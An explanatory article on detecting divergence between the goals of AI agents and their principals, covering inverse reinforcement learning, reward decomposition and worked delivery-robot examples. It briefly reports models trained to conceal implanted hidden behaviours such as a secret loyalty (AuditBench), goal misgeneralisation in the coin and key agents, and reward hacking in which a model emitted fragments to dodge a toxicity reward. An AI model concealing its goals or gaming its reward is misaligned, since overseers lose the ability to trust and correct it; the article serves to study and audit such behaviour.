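# Extracting and comparing the goals of AI agents and people to detect divergence

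## What a goal hierarchy is and what comparing two involves

Comparing goals is a proposed safeguard for artificial intelligence systems that act on someone's behalf. It involves describing, in the same structured form, what the system pursues and what the person it serves wants, then finding the differences before the system acts on them. The trained system is the agent, and the person or group it acts for is the principal, economists' term for anyone who delegates a task. Calling a machine an agent need not imply anything about its inner life. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses the word for anything that can usefully be described as pursuing goals, including people, companies and robots.

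An agent that has behaved well so far may not want what its principal wants, because different goals can lead to the same actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its training record would have been the same whether its goal was to reach the coin or the spot.

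In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both under every condition that training covers. They prove that a training method that accepts any agent that performs optimally under those conditions may produce one that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions. The proof gives no estimate of how often this happens.

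Asking an agent about its goals is not a reliable way to learn them. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models, each implanted with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked directly. Because their makers trained them to conceal the behaviours, they are evidence that a model can hide such things, but not of how many ordinary models do.

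### A delivery robot and three routes

A robot that carries parcels through a town, for example, might choose among three routes. Each route has scores for time saved, battery saved and distance kept from people. Route A scores (4, 2, 0), route B (1, 1, 3) and route C (3, 0, 2). The principal cares most about distance from people, and gives the three scores weights of 1, 1 and 3. Route B is then worth 1×1 + 1×1 + 3×3 = 11. Two robots apply other weights to the same scores.

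| Route | Principal (1, 1, 3) | Robot 1 (2, 1, 1) | Robot 2 (1, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 2, 0) | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| B (1, 1, 3) | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| C (3, 0, 2) | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Robot 1 ranks the routes in exactly the reverse of the principal's order. Robot 2 ranks them just as the principal does.

### Ways of writing goals down

A goal hierarchy is a structure in which lower goals serve or make up higher ones, with weights or an order of priority among them. Most methods extract only part of this structure, and they differ in which part.

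A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A complete policy would specify how the agent will behave but not explain why. Observers do not have the complete policy, only a record of what the agent did in the situations that came up.

A reward function gives a number to each situation or step, and the total over time measures success. Value is the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation or an action, with later rewards usually counting for less. Suppose a robot's stop at a charging point earns no reward but leads two steps later to a delivery worth 10. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the stop has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that believes the charger is broken will put the value at zero, even if it has the same reward function. Value therefore depends on both what an agent wants and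 what it expects, so two agents with identical goals can assign different values to the same situation or action.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from most to least preferred but doesn't show how strongly one is preferred to another. The principal's ordering is B, C, A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) sets out two conditions that theorists commonly impose. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the chooser ranks B at least as high as C, and C at least as high as A, they also rank B at least as high as A. People can violate both conditions. Completeness fails, for example, when someone has no view on whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A method that requires a complete ranking will still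 record an answer for them.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If only the order counts, 11, 9 and 6 carry no more information than 3, 2 and 1. If the numbers also govern choices between gambles, the relative sizes of the gaps matter too. A principal with utilities of 11 for B, 9 for C and 6 for A is indifferent between a sure C and a gamble that gives B with probability 0.6 and A otherwise, because 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 6 = 9. Robot 2, with utilities of 8, 7 and 6, is indifferent when the probability of B is 0.5. If the probability is 0.55, the principal takes the sure C and Robot 2 takes the gamble, although they rank the three routes the same way. Some orderings can't be represented by a utility function. Korinek and Balwit give the example of lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration has absolute priority and the others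 only break ties.

The delivery example uses weighted reward parts. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines the reward of a situation *s* as R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the situation's features and w lists the weight on each. This form shows exactly where two parties differ. Robot 2 and the principal, for example, differ only in the weight on distance. Reward decomposition, the practice of splitting an agent's reward into named parts, is intended to make such comparisons possible by design. However, adding up the parts works only if the importance of each does not depend on the others. If the principal minds closeness to people far more when the robot is moving fast, no single weight on distance will be right.

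A list of weights also leaves out why each part matters, which a goal tree records. Terminal goals, or ends, are at the top, and someone wants them for their own sake. Instrumental goals, or means, are below them, and someone wants these because of what they lead to. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney gives the example of an oil pipeline in *Value-Focused Thinking*. Following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents in operation. Fewer accidents mean less loss of life and less environmental damage. They also keep the pipeline running, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. One means can thus serve several ends, so the "tree" is often a network.

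Keeney warns against scoring means alongside ends, because that counts the same thing twice. If the robot's principal wants it to keep its distance from people only to prevent collisions, adding "collisions avoided" as a fourth part inflates the importance of safety without anyone having decided to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix the two. A list of weights alone doesn't show which goals serve which others. A tree alone does, but it doesn't show how much of one end is worth giving up for another. Keeney adds that information through explicit trade-offs, such as whether it is worth 30 million dollars to cut the yearly chance of an offshore platform failing from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

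### Different ends, different weights, different beliefs

An agent and its principal may have different ends, as with the agent that went to the coin's old position. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes another case, taken from earlier work by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training, boxes outnumbered keys, so picking up every key helped the agent earn reward. In testing, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. It acted as if collecting keys were an end, though its designers had meant keys only as a means of opening boxes. The paper calls this failure goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from incompetence in new surroundings, because the agent was still competent.

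The parties may instead share every end but weigh the ends differently. Robot 1's divergence is visible on its first trip, when it takes route A. Robot 2 takes route B and ranks A, B and C exactly as the principal does, so its different weights go undetected until the town opens route D, which scores (5, 2, 1). The principal still prefers B, by 11 to 10, but Robot 2 prefers D, by 9 to 8.

Many different weights produce the same ranking of those three routes. Suppose the weights on time and battery stay at 1 and the weight on distance is *w*. The order B, C, A appears for every *w* above 1.5, but B beats D only when *w* is above 2.5. A robot with a distance weight between 1.5 and 2.5 therefore ranks the first three routes as the principal does but disagrees with the principal about the fourth. More trips along A, B and C would not have revealed this disagreement.

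An agent and its principal can also choose differently because their beliefs differ. Suppose a robot has exactly the principal's weights but a faulty map, which shows route B passing close to a school gate. The robot gives B a distance score of 1 instead of the correct 3, which lowers B's total from 11 to 5, so it takes route C. Strictly, this is not a divergence of goals, if divergence means a difference in goals that would lead agent and principal to want different actions in some situation. But someone who sees only which route the robot takes can't tell the two cases apart.

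It can also be hidden in the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. The system could have either of two internal models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are related, and both predict exactly the results that doctors observe under either treatment. For patients on a further drug that fixes their blood pressure, one model predicts a better average outcome from the second treatment (0.8 against 0.2), while the other predicts a better one from the first (0.8 against 0.4). The system's goal stays the same, but an observer who knows that goal and all the past data still cannot tell which treatment the system will choose for these patients.

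The principal may be the one with the mistaken belief. *Goal Alignment* (2023) argues that people state goals based on what they expect the machine to do with those goals, so a false belief about the machine distorts the goal they state. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a user is so confused about what two buttons do that no reward function would both produce the outcome the user wants and seem correct to the user.

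The three sources call for different remedies. A corrected map fixes the behaviour of the robot that has the right weights, but it only helps Robot 1 find fast routes through crowds. Ngo and colleagues argue more generally that a better model of the world can make matters worse when a planning agent has the wrong goal, because the agent then plans more competently towards it.

### The steps of a comparison

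Any comparison has to begin by extracting goals from the agent, and researchers disagree about how. Some hold that an agent's behavior, across enough situations, reveals its reward function, which inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) describes monitoring of this general kind as a leading proposal for verifying alignment. Others think designers should build agents whose rewards come in named parts, so that there is less to infer. A third approach is to offer the agent many choices between outcomes and fit a ranking to its answers. A fourth is to look inside the network for the internal states that carry its goals. Critics of all these approaches argue that there is no single hierarchy to extract. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well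 a formal model fits a system, and so cannot be objective.

The next step is to extract the principal's goals. Analysts can again infer goals from conduct or fit rankings, and some hold that they should write people's goals down with them, in structured interviews of the kind Keeney recommends. This step deserves as much suspicion as the first. Korinek and Balwit treat working out what the principal wants as a separate source of failure, because people often grasp their goals intuitively but cannot put them into words.

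The two accounts then need the same vocabulary and scale. Scale is easier to match. Weights of (2, 2, 6) express the same preferences as (1, 1, 3), and if an engineer records distance in units twice as large, the principal's weight of 3 becomes 6 though the preferences are unchanged. Vocabulary is harder because two parties may use one label for different things. "Distance kept from people" could mean the average distance or the closest approach. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the difficulty of naming a goal with a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. Its goal might be that piece or any piece, eaten now or secured for later, and its run fits all of these. Formal work tends to assume a shared vocabulary. Friedl and colleagues stipulate that human and agent share one set of variables. Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption, and defend it partly by arguing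 that newer robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants, and ask for the missing ones.

Once both accounts are in the same terms, there are several ways to measure the gap between them, including subtracting weights. Brown and colleagues measure the loss to the principal. They count an agent as aligned to within a margin ε if, from every starting situation, its policy earns at most ε less than the best policy would, by the human's reward function. The choice of measure matters even in the small example. With all four routes open, Robot 1 scores D at 13 and takes it, as Robot 2 does. Both robots therefore leave the principal one point short of the best route, although Robot 1's weights are much further from the principal's than Robot 2's are.

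Last, the measured gap has to predict conduct in situations that weren't used to measure it, as route D did for Robot 2. Brown and colleagues went some way towards this in a simulated driving task. When a computer program with a known reward function stood in for the human, their best tests sorted candidate sets of reward weights into aligned and misaligned without error, and one perfect test needed only six questions. A first pilot with preferences from real people produced a test that was right 72 per cent of the time. Both results measure how well the tests sort reward weights, not how a car that passed would drive on a road unlike the simulated one.

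## The case for inferring goals from behaviour

People and trained agents both leave records of what they do. An analyst can apply the same procedure to both records and estimate how much weight each party gives to the same list of features. Other kinds of evidence are easier to get from one party than the other. People will usually answer questions about their goals, while the models in *AuditBench* hid their implanted behaviours. Researchers can inspect every number inside a neural network but have nothing comparable for the person it acts for.

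Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argue that the reward function is generally the most compact and transferable description of a task, because anyone who has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. This also makes reward functions useful for comparing goals. For example, reward weights inferred from a log of trips along routes A, B and C can be used to make a prediction about route D before it opens.

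### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An observer sees an agent behaving optimally in a known environment and has to infer its reward function. Ng and Russell first described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and there are many. For example, if a delivery robot always chooses route B and its weights on time and battery are fixed at 1, any weight on distance above 4/3 explains the choice. A reward of zero for everything also explains it, because every route is then equally good.

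Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They propose choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find efficiently. For the delivery robot, a rule of this kind would give a definite but rather arbitrary answer. It would set the distance weight to whatever maximum the analyst had chosen, because B's lead grows as the weight increases.

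Assuming perfect behaviour also means that a single mistake can distort the inferred goal. Suppose the robot took B ninety-nine times and A once by mistake. If every choice had to be optimal, the distance weight would have to be exactly 4/3, where the two routes tie. Later methods therefore treat choices as noisy.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin by adding up the features along each path the agent took and averaging the totals over all its trips. They then look for a probability distribution over paths that predicts the same averages. Many distributions do. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow, because any other would build in preferences for which the record gives no evidence. For an environment without randomness, the result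 is

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z,

where f lists the path's feature totals, θ lists the weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. This is the softmax rule. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

To find the weights, a computer starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts each weight by the observed average score minus the predicted one. Suppose a robot makes ten trips, seven along B, two along C and one along A. Its average scores are 1.7 for time, 0.9 for battery and 2.5 for distance from people. If all the weights start at zero, the model treats the routes as equally likely and predicts averages of 2.67, 1 and 1.67. The first adjustment lowers the weight on time, raises the weight on distance and barely changes the weight on battery. The computer stops when the predicted averages match the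 observed ones.

At that point the model earns exactly as much reward as the demonstrator would, whatever the demonstrator's real weights are, provided that the real reward is a weighted sum of the same features. This is enough for imitating the demonstrator but less reassuring for comparing goals, because the guarantee covers only the reward earned and holds even if the inferred weights are wrong.

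Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and each junction by the kind of turn. On trips not used to fit the model, the route it rated most likely shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers prefer faster roads. The gain is modest, but the fitted model also gives a penalty in seconds for each kind of turn and road, including a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment. There is one set of penalties for all 25 drivers, so they describe the group rather than any one driver. A self-driving taxi in the same city would leave the same kind of GPS traces, and the same program could estimate penalties for its turns too.

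### A probability for every reward function

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir argue that there is usually too little evidence to identify one answer. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its next action may lead to any of three places. A high reward in any of the three would explain why it returns, so they calculate a probability for every candidate reward function.

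The calculation begins with a prior, which is how probable each reward function seemed before anyone watched the agent. An analyst who knows nothing can treat all of them alike. One who expects most situations to earn no reward can favour functions close to zero. Next comes the likelihood, the probability that an agent with a given reward function R would act as this one did. For an action *a* in situation *s*, it is proportional to

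exp(α · Q(s, a, R)),

where Q is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α expresses the analyst's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows its mistakes disappear. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the observed actions by the prior, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, the analyst's revised view.

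For the delivery robots, each trip is a single choice, so Q is the route's total score. At α = 1, the three sets of weights give these probabilities.

| Route taken | Principal's weights | Robot 1's weights | Robot 2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Suppose an analyst thinks a robot is equally likely to have the principal's weights or Robot 1's, and then sees it take A. After that single trip, the posterior probability that it has Robot 1's weights is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.006), or about 0.99. A trip along C would have left the probability at 0.5, because both sets of weights make C equally likely.

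Robot 2 is harder to tell from the principal. If the analyst starts out considering their weights equally likely, one trip along B raises the probability that the chooser has the principal's weights to only 0.57, and it takes eleven in a row to pass 0.95. Both sets of weights rank these routes in the same order, so the analyst can distinguish them only by how often the chooser takes a lower-ranked route. Under the softmax rule, that frequency depends on the gaps between the routes' scores. A single trip along A, for example, is 15 times as likely under Robot 2's weights as under the principal's. The inference depends on the softmax rule being a fair model of how the chooser errs.

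Observing an agent in a better-chosen situation reveals more about its goals than a longer log. Once route D is open, a trip along B favours the principal's weights by 2.8 to 1, up from 1.3 to 1, and three such trips in a row raise the probability of those weights above 0.95. In a 1998 statement of the problem, which Ramachandran and Amir quote, Russell said an observer needs the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

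The sensory inputs matter because a robot can have the principal's weights and still choose a different route, as the robot with the faulty map does when it takes C. If an analyst scores the routes using the true map, Robot 2's weights explain that choice twice as well as the principal's do. If the analyst uses the robot's own map instead, the principal's weights predict C with a probability of 0.94. IRL can therefore distinguish a false belief from a different goal, but only if the analyst has an independent way to learn what the agent believes.

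The result also depends on α. At α = 0.1, the trip along A that was nearly conclusive evidence against Robot 1 would count against it by only 1.6 to 1. Where the softmax is applied matters too, as Ziebart and colleagues show with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their formula gives each route a probability of one third. Applying the softmax to each action, as Ramachandran and Amir do, gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. An analyst who used one formula for the person and the other for the agent could mistake the difference between the formulas for a difference in goals.

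A realistic problem has infinitely many possible reward functions, so they can't be listed in a table as three can. Ramachandran and Amir's program takes a random walk through them. It is more likely to step to a neighbouring function if that function is more probable, and it uses the functions it visits as a sample of the posterior. On simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, the average of that sample was closer to the true reward than the answer from Ng and Russell's algorithm. The agents in those tests were imperfect, which the method was designed to handle.

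### Reconstructing what a language model was trained for

A language model's outputs are also behaviour. Developers often shape them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model, usually fitted to people's ratings, scores the outputs and an algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could recover such a reward. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to reconstruct that reward without the classifier, by pairing non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before training. They fitted a reward to score the non-toxic output in each pair higher, penalising wrong rankings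 more heavily than they rewarded correct ones.

The reward reconstructed from the smaller model labelled 84 per cent of test sentences correctly, and the one from the larger model 89 per cent. Both did slightly better than the original classifier. These figures measure agreement with human labels, not fidelity to the reward used in training, since a perfect copy would have repeated the original's mistakes. The rewards also differed on individual sentences. Deleting the insult from a rude remark about editing Wikipedia raised the original reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but raised the reward recovered from the smaller model only from 1.37 to 1.39.

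Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train fresh copies of the starting models. Before this training, the smaller model had a 12.4 per cent probability of producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts. Training with the original reward reduced this to 6.7 per cent, and training with the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2 per cent. For the larger model, the corresponding figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent, so the original reward had hardly any effect for the recovered one to reproduce.

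The fitting also produced 60 different rewards for the smaller model, one for each pass through the data. Eight of them sorted text about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some penalised toxic text severely, while others mainly rewarded clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues welcome this variety because a practitioner can pick the reward that suits the task. But it makes comparing goals harder, because two rewards extracted from the same model could appear to come from models with different goals.

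### The Alignment Auditor

The natural response is to compute a posterior over rewards, as several of the same researchers did in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). They again trained models against a toxicity classifier. They gave each prompt to the model before and after training and collected a pair of continuations, each about 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They turned each continuation into a fixed-length list of numbers taken from the language model's representation of the text, and defined its reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, the softmax rule for two options, in which the chance of choosing one over the other depends on the difference between their scores. They assumed that the trained model always prefers its own continuation to the earlier model's, apart from noise.

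For Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, the inferred reward identified the trained model's continuation in 75 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For a model eight times larger, it did so in 77 per cent. On a second task, where the reward was helpfulness, the figure was about 73 per cent for both models.

Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining uncertainty as the logarithm of the volume of plausible weights, so lower numbers mean less uncertainty. It was −196 after one round and −897 after five. That drop is a total over every weight. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, and if each has its own weight, the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29 per cent. Accuracy on pairs did not improve (76 per cent with one round,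 75 with five), although the reward became better at separating individual toxic texts from clean ones. A posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, even when the model behind it is wrong, so narrowing alone is weak evidence that the inferred goal is right.

To test whether the method could flag its own untrustworthy answers, the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and measured how often an output from one of these prompts got a higher warning score than an output from a clean one. This happened 86 to 88 per cent of the time when the warning signal was the variance of the inferred reward, compared with 55 to 58 per cent, barely better than chance, when it was the toxicity classifier. The variance is therefore useful for flagging unfamiliar text. Some of its success comes from arithmetic, however, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away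 from their average in the training data. The keywords were also in the prompts, not in the model's training objective, so the test does not show that the method would detect an agent with a hidden goal.

Retraining a model on the inferred reward gives stronger evidence. Bou and colleagues retrained the original model using the average of the posterior over rewards, and the rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the reward was for. In this case, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". A reward can therefore sort existing text tolerably well and still describe a goal badly, which becomes clear only when a model is trained on it.

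The experiment differs from a real audit in ways that mostly made it easier. The researchers knew the true reward and could check their results against it. A 20-token continuation is too short to contain a plan, whereas the goals that worry people tend to show up over many steps. The pairs also capture only what training changed. If the model had a goal before training and kept it, both continuations will tend to reflect it equally, and the difference between them won't show it. An auditor looking for divergence would want to know about that goal too.

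Neither study applied its procedure to a principal. That should be possible, since the Bradley–Terry model can also be fitted to a person's choices between continuations. But Bou and colleagues take each model's features from its own internal representation, so the weights for two models apply to different features. A fair comparison would need to compute the same features from text for every person and model. Even then, the features would be unlabelled, so subtracting one set of weights from another would not tell the analyst what the disagreement was about.

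### Rewards written as programs

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) deals with the naming problem by having a language model write the reward function as a Python program. The language model receives examples of expert and random behaviour and drafts several programs, each of which takes a situation and returns a number. A score measures how well each program gives high numbers to the expert's situations and low numbers to the others. The language model then receives one of the better programs, along with situations it scored wrongly, and writes an improved version. The best versions go into the next round. In some experiments the researchers also trained an agent on the winning program and added its behaviour to the bad examples, which exposes loopholes in the program.

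One test used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as going to a red ball. Programs inferred from only eight expert demonstrations per task perfectly distinguished expert situations from others on new data. Agents trained on a single program covering many tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. An older IRL method that represents the reward as a neural network reached 31 per cent with 2,000 demonstrations per task.

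Goals written as programs are easier to compare because a person can read them. An early program for BabyAI gave full marks if the agent was next to the target object or if the object had vanished from view, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. A later version gave full marks only if the agent was facing the object, and none if the object was out of sight. A reader can see exactly how the two goals differ. An analyst with one program for the agent and another for the principal could also run both on thousands of invented situations and ask the principal about those where the scores disagree.

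Readable code also makes errors easier to spot. On a task that required opening two doors in order, Sapora and colleagues found that the program often didn't check the order. On another, which required sorting balls into rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up both balls and dropping them anywhere. A reader who knows the task can notice the missing condition, and an example of the doors opening in the wrong order would correct the first error. Some goals are hard to write as code. Sapora and colleagues give the example of navigating to a cat, because no short program can recognise a cat from raw pixels.

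A subtler risk comes from the language model's assumptions about what people usually want, which are probably a large part of why eight demonstrations suffice. For the agent that always ran to a coin in the same place, the model might well write a program that rewards reaching the coin rather than the spot. It would then write much the same program for the principal, and comparing the two programs would show no divergence.

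## The case for building agents whose rewards come in named parts

The designer of a reward function knows what went into it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system for playing the video game Dota 2, whose reward combined more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. An agent ordinarily receives only the total during training, so anyone who later asks what it was pursuing has to infer the answer from its behaviour. Supporters of reward decomposition would keep the quantities apart throughout training, so that the finished agent has a separate estimate for each.

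In the delivery example, Robot 2's trips along routes A, B and C reveal little about its lower weight on distance from people. If the robot kept the parts of its reward separate, an analyst could see how its estimate for route B differs from the principal's before it made any trips. The robot's estimate would be 1 for time, 1 for battery and 6 for distance, while the principal's weights give 1, 1 and 9.

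### A value for every part

The reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is a sum of *n* named parts:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a).

The agent learns one action-value function for each part. Q₁(s, a), for example, is the total reward of the first kind that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and then follows its usual policy. If every part assumes the same policy, the values add up as the rewards do:

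Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

The agent takes the action with the largest sum. For a single delivery, Robot 1 values route A at 8 + 2 + 0 = 10.

This structure began as a way to speed up learning. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues reasoned that an agent should learn the value of one pellet in a maze faster than the value of the whole game, because the pellet's value depends on far fewer facts. They gave every pellet, fruit and ghost in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man its own reward function. Their agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

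The designers still had to decide how much each part should count. They first set the penalty for touching a ghost at 1,000. When only a few pellets were left, the ghost penalties outweighed the rewards for eating them, and the agent had trouble finishing the level. They fixed this by rescaling the parts that earned points and reducing the penalty to 10.

### Parts that assume different futures

Juozapaitis and colleagues wanted to use the separate values as explanations, but found the Hybrid Reward Architecture unsuitable because it trains each part as if all the agent's later choices will serve that part alone. In practice, the agent makes each choice for all the parts together.

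Suppose Robot 1 must first choose between a north road, which leads to a fork between routes A and B, and a south road, which leads only to route C. Suppose also that later rewards count in full. The time part's value for the north road is 8, calculated as if the robot will take A at the fork. The battery part adds 2, also calculated for A, and the distance part adds 3, calculated for B. The total is 13, but A is worth only 10 to this robot and B only 6. If C were worth 12, the robot would still go north, even though C is better than both A and B.

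The correction is small. After a step that leads to situation s′, the original method moves each part's estimate towards

r_c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward just received for part *c*, γ is the factor by which a step of delay shrinks a reward, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the action a⁺ that has the highest total over all the parts, and then move each estimate towards

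r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺).

In the example, the value of every part is now calculated assuming route A, so the north road is worth 8 + 2 + 0 = 10. The method provably converges to the best overall policy and to the correct value for each part if a table stores every value and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. There is no such guarantee when a neural network replaces the table.

They compared the methods in a small grid world with gold, cliffs, a monster and a treasure that ended the game. An agent trained in the original way stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its separate values showed that it did this because every action that kept the game going got credit for gold the agent might still collect, while taking the treasure did not. A neural-network version of the corrected method learned the best policy, and its values for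 each part were close to the true ones.

### Which reasons are enough

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the values of the two actions part by part. They call the result a reward difference explanation and usually draw it as a bar chart. For Robot 1's choice of route A over route B, the differences are +6 for time, +1 for battery and −3 for distance, which add up to +4.

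With ten or more parts, such a chart becomes hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation lists only enough advantages to outweigh the chosen action's disadvantages. To find them, we total the disadvantages, then add advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds that total. Route A's disadvantages total 3 and Robot 1 gains 6 points on time, so time alone is a sufficient reason and the battery can be left out. When Robot 2 chooses route D over route B, the differences are +4 for time, +1 for battery and −4 for distance. The gain on time only equals the loss on distance, so a sufficient explanation has to include the battery too.

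The full definition also includes a list of disadvantages that shows why every reason on the first list is necessary. This second list contains the fewest disadvantages that together exceed the sum of the first list without its smallest reason. For Robot 1, time is the only reason on the first list, so removing it leaves a sum of zero. Distance, the only disadvantage, exceeds zero, so the second list contains only distance.

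These charts can surprise the people who designed the reward. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft earns reward for landing safely and loses it for crashing or burning fuel. It also earns shaping rewards, which are extra points for progress, such as slowing down or getting closer to the landing pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards determined nearly all the choices of agents that landed well. Even close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the sufficient reasons for firing the main engine were speed and distance to the pad. Because the agents landed safely, their behaviour gave no sign that the designers' main aim had so little influence on their choices.

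### Adding the principal's weights

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that explanations based on reward need further steps before people can act on them. For someone checking an agent's goals, an obvious step is to add a second set of bars calculated with the principal's weights. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) supplies the mathematics. If each part's reward is a weight multiplied by an unweighted score, the total value is

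Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a),

where each Q is now unweighted. The weights are outside the learned values, so an analyst can replace them without retraining and evaluate the same policy by anyone's standards.

| Part | Route A minus route B, unweighted | With Robot 1's weights | With the principal's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | +3 | +6 | +3 |
| Battery | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Distance | −3 | −3 | −9 |
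| Total | | +4 | −5 |

The table shows that the parties disagree and why. Robot 1 counts the time saved twice as heavily as the principal does, and the lost distance a third as heavily. The comparison only works if both sets of weights use the same scale.

When one choice leads to another, the learned values in the principal's column assume that the agent will make the later choices. In the example of the north and south roads, Robot 1 will choose A at the fork, so the principal's weights value the north road at 6 and the south road, which leads to C, at 9. The column correctly shows that the principal would be better off if this robot went south. But a principal who was driving would go north, as the robot does, and then take B, which is worth 11. The two disagree only at the fork, so the higher value for south should not be read as a disagreement about the first turning.

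Two trained agents may also choose differently because one is less capable. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that compares policies trained on different rewards, filters out disagreements due to ability, and explains only those due to preference. An audit would need a similar filter if a trained policy also represented the principal.

### What people learn from the charts

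Reward decomposition belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make trained agents' behaviour understandable. Some methods in this field produce policies simple enough to read, such as decision trees. Others explain a policy after training, using tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected a decision. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) lists ten methods that explain an action by the reward the agent expects, and eight of them use decomposition. Only 55 of the 238 papers in the field that the survey covers include a user study.

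*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent control a tank that had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent's reward had six parts, covering damage to forts and towns and their destruction. Each participant saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. They predicted each attack before seeing any explanation of it, and at the end they described how the agent made decisions.

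Only the group with both displays described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. With the groups pooled, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who had not. However, participants' predictions did not improve during the session. At three decision points, people with both displays predicted worst and those with no explanation predicted best. At another, everyone who had only the reward bars was wrong. The tank's own health was crucial to that decision, but none of the six bars represented it.

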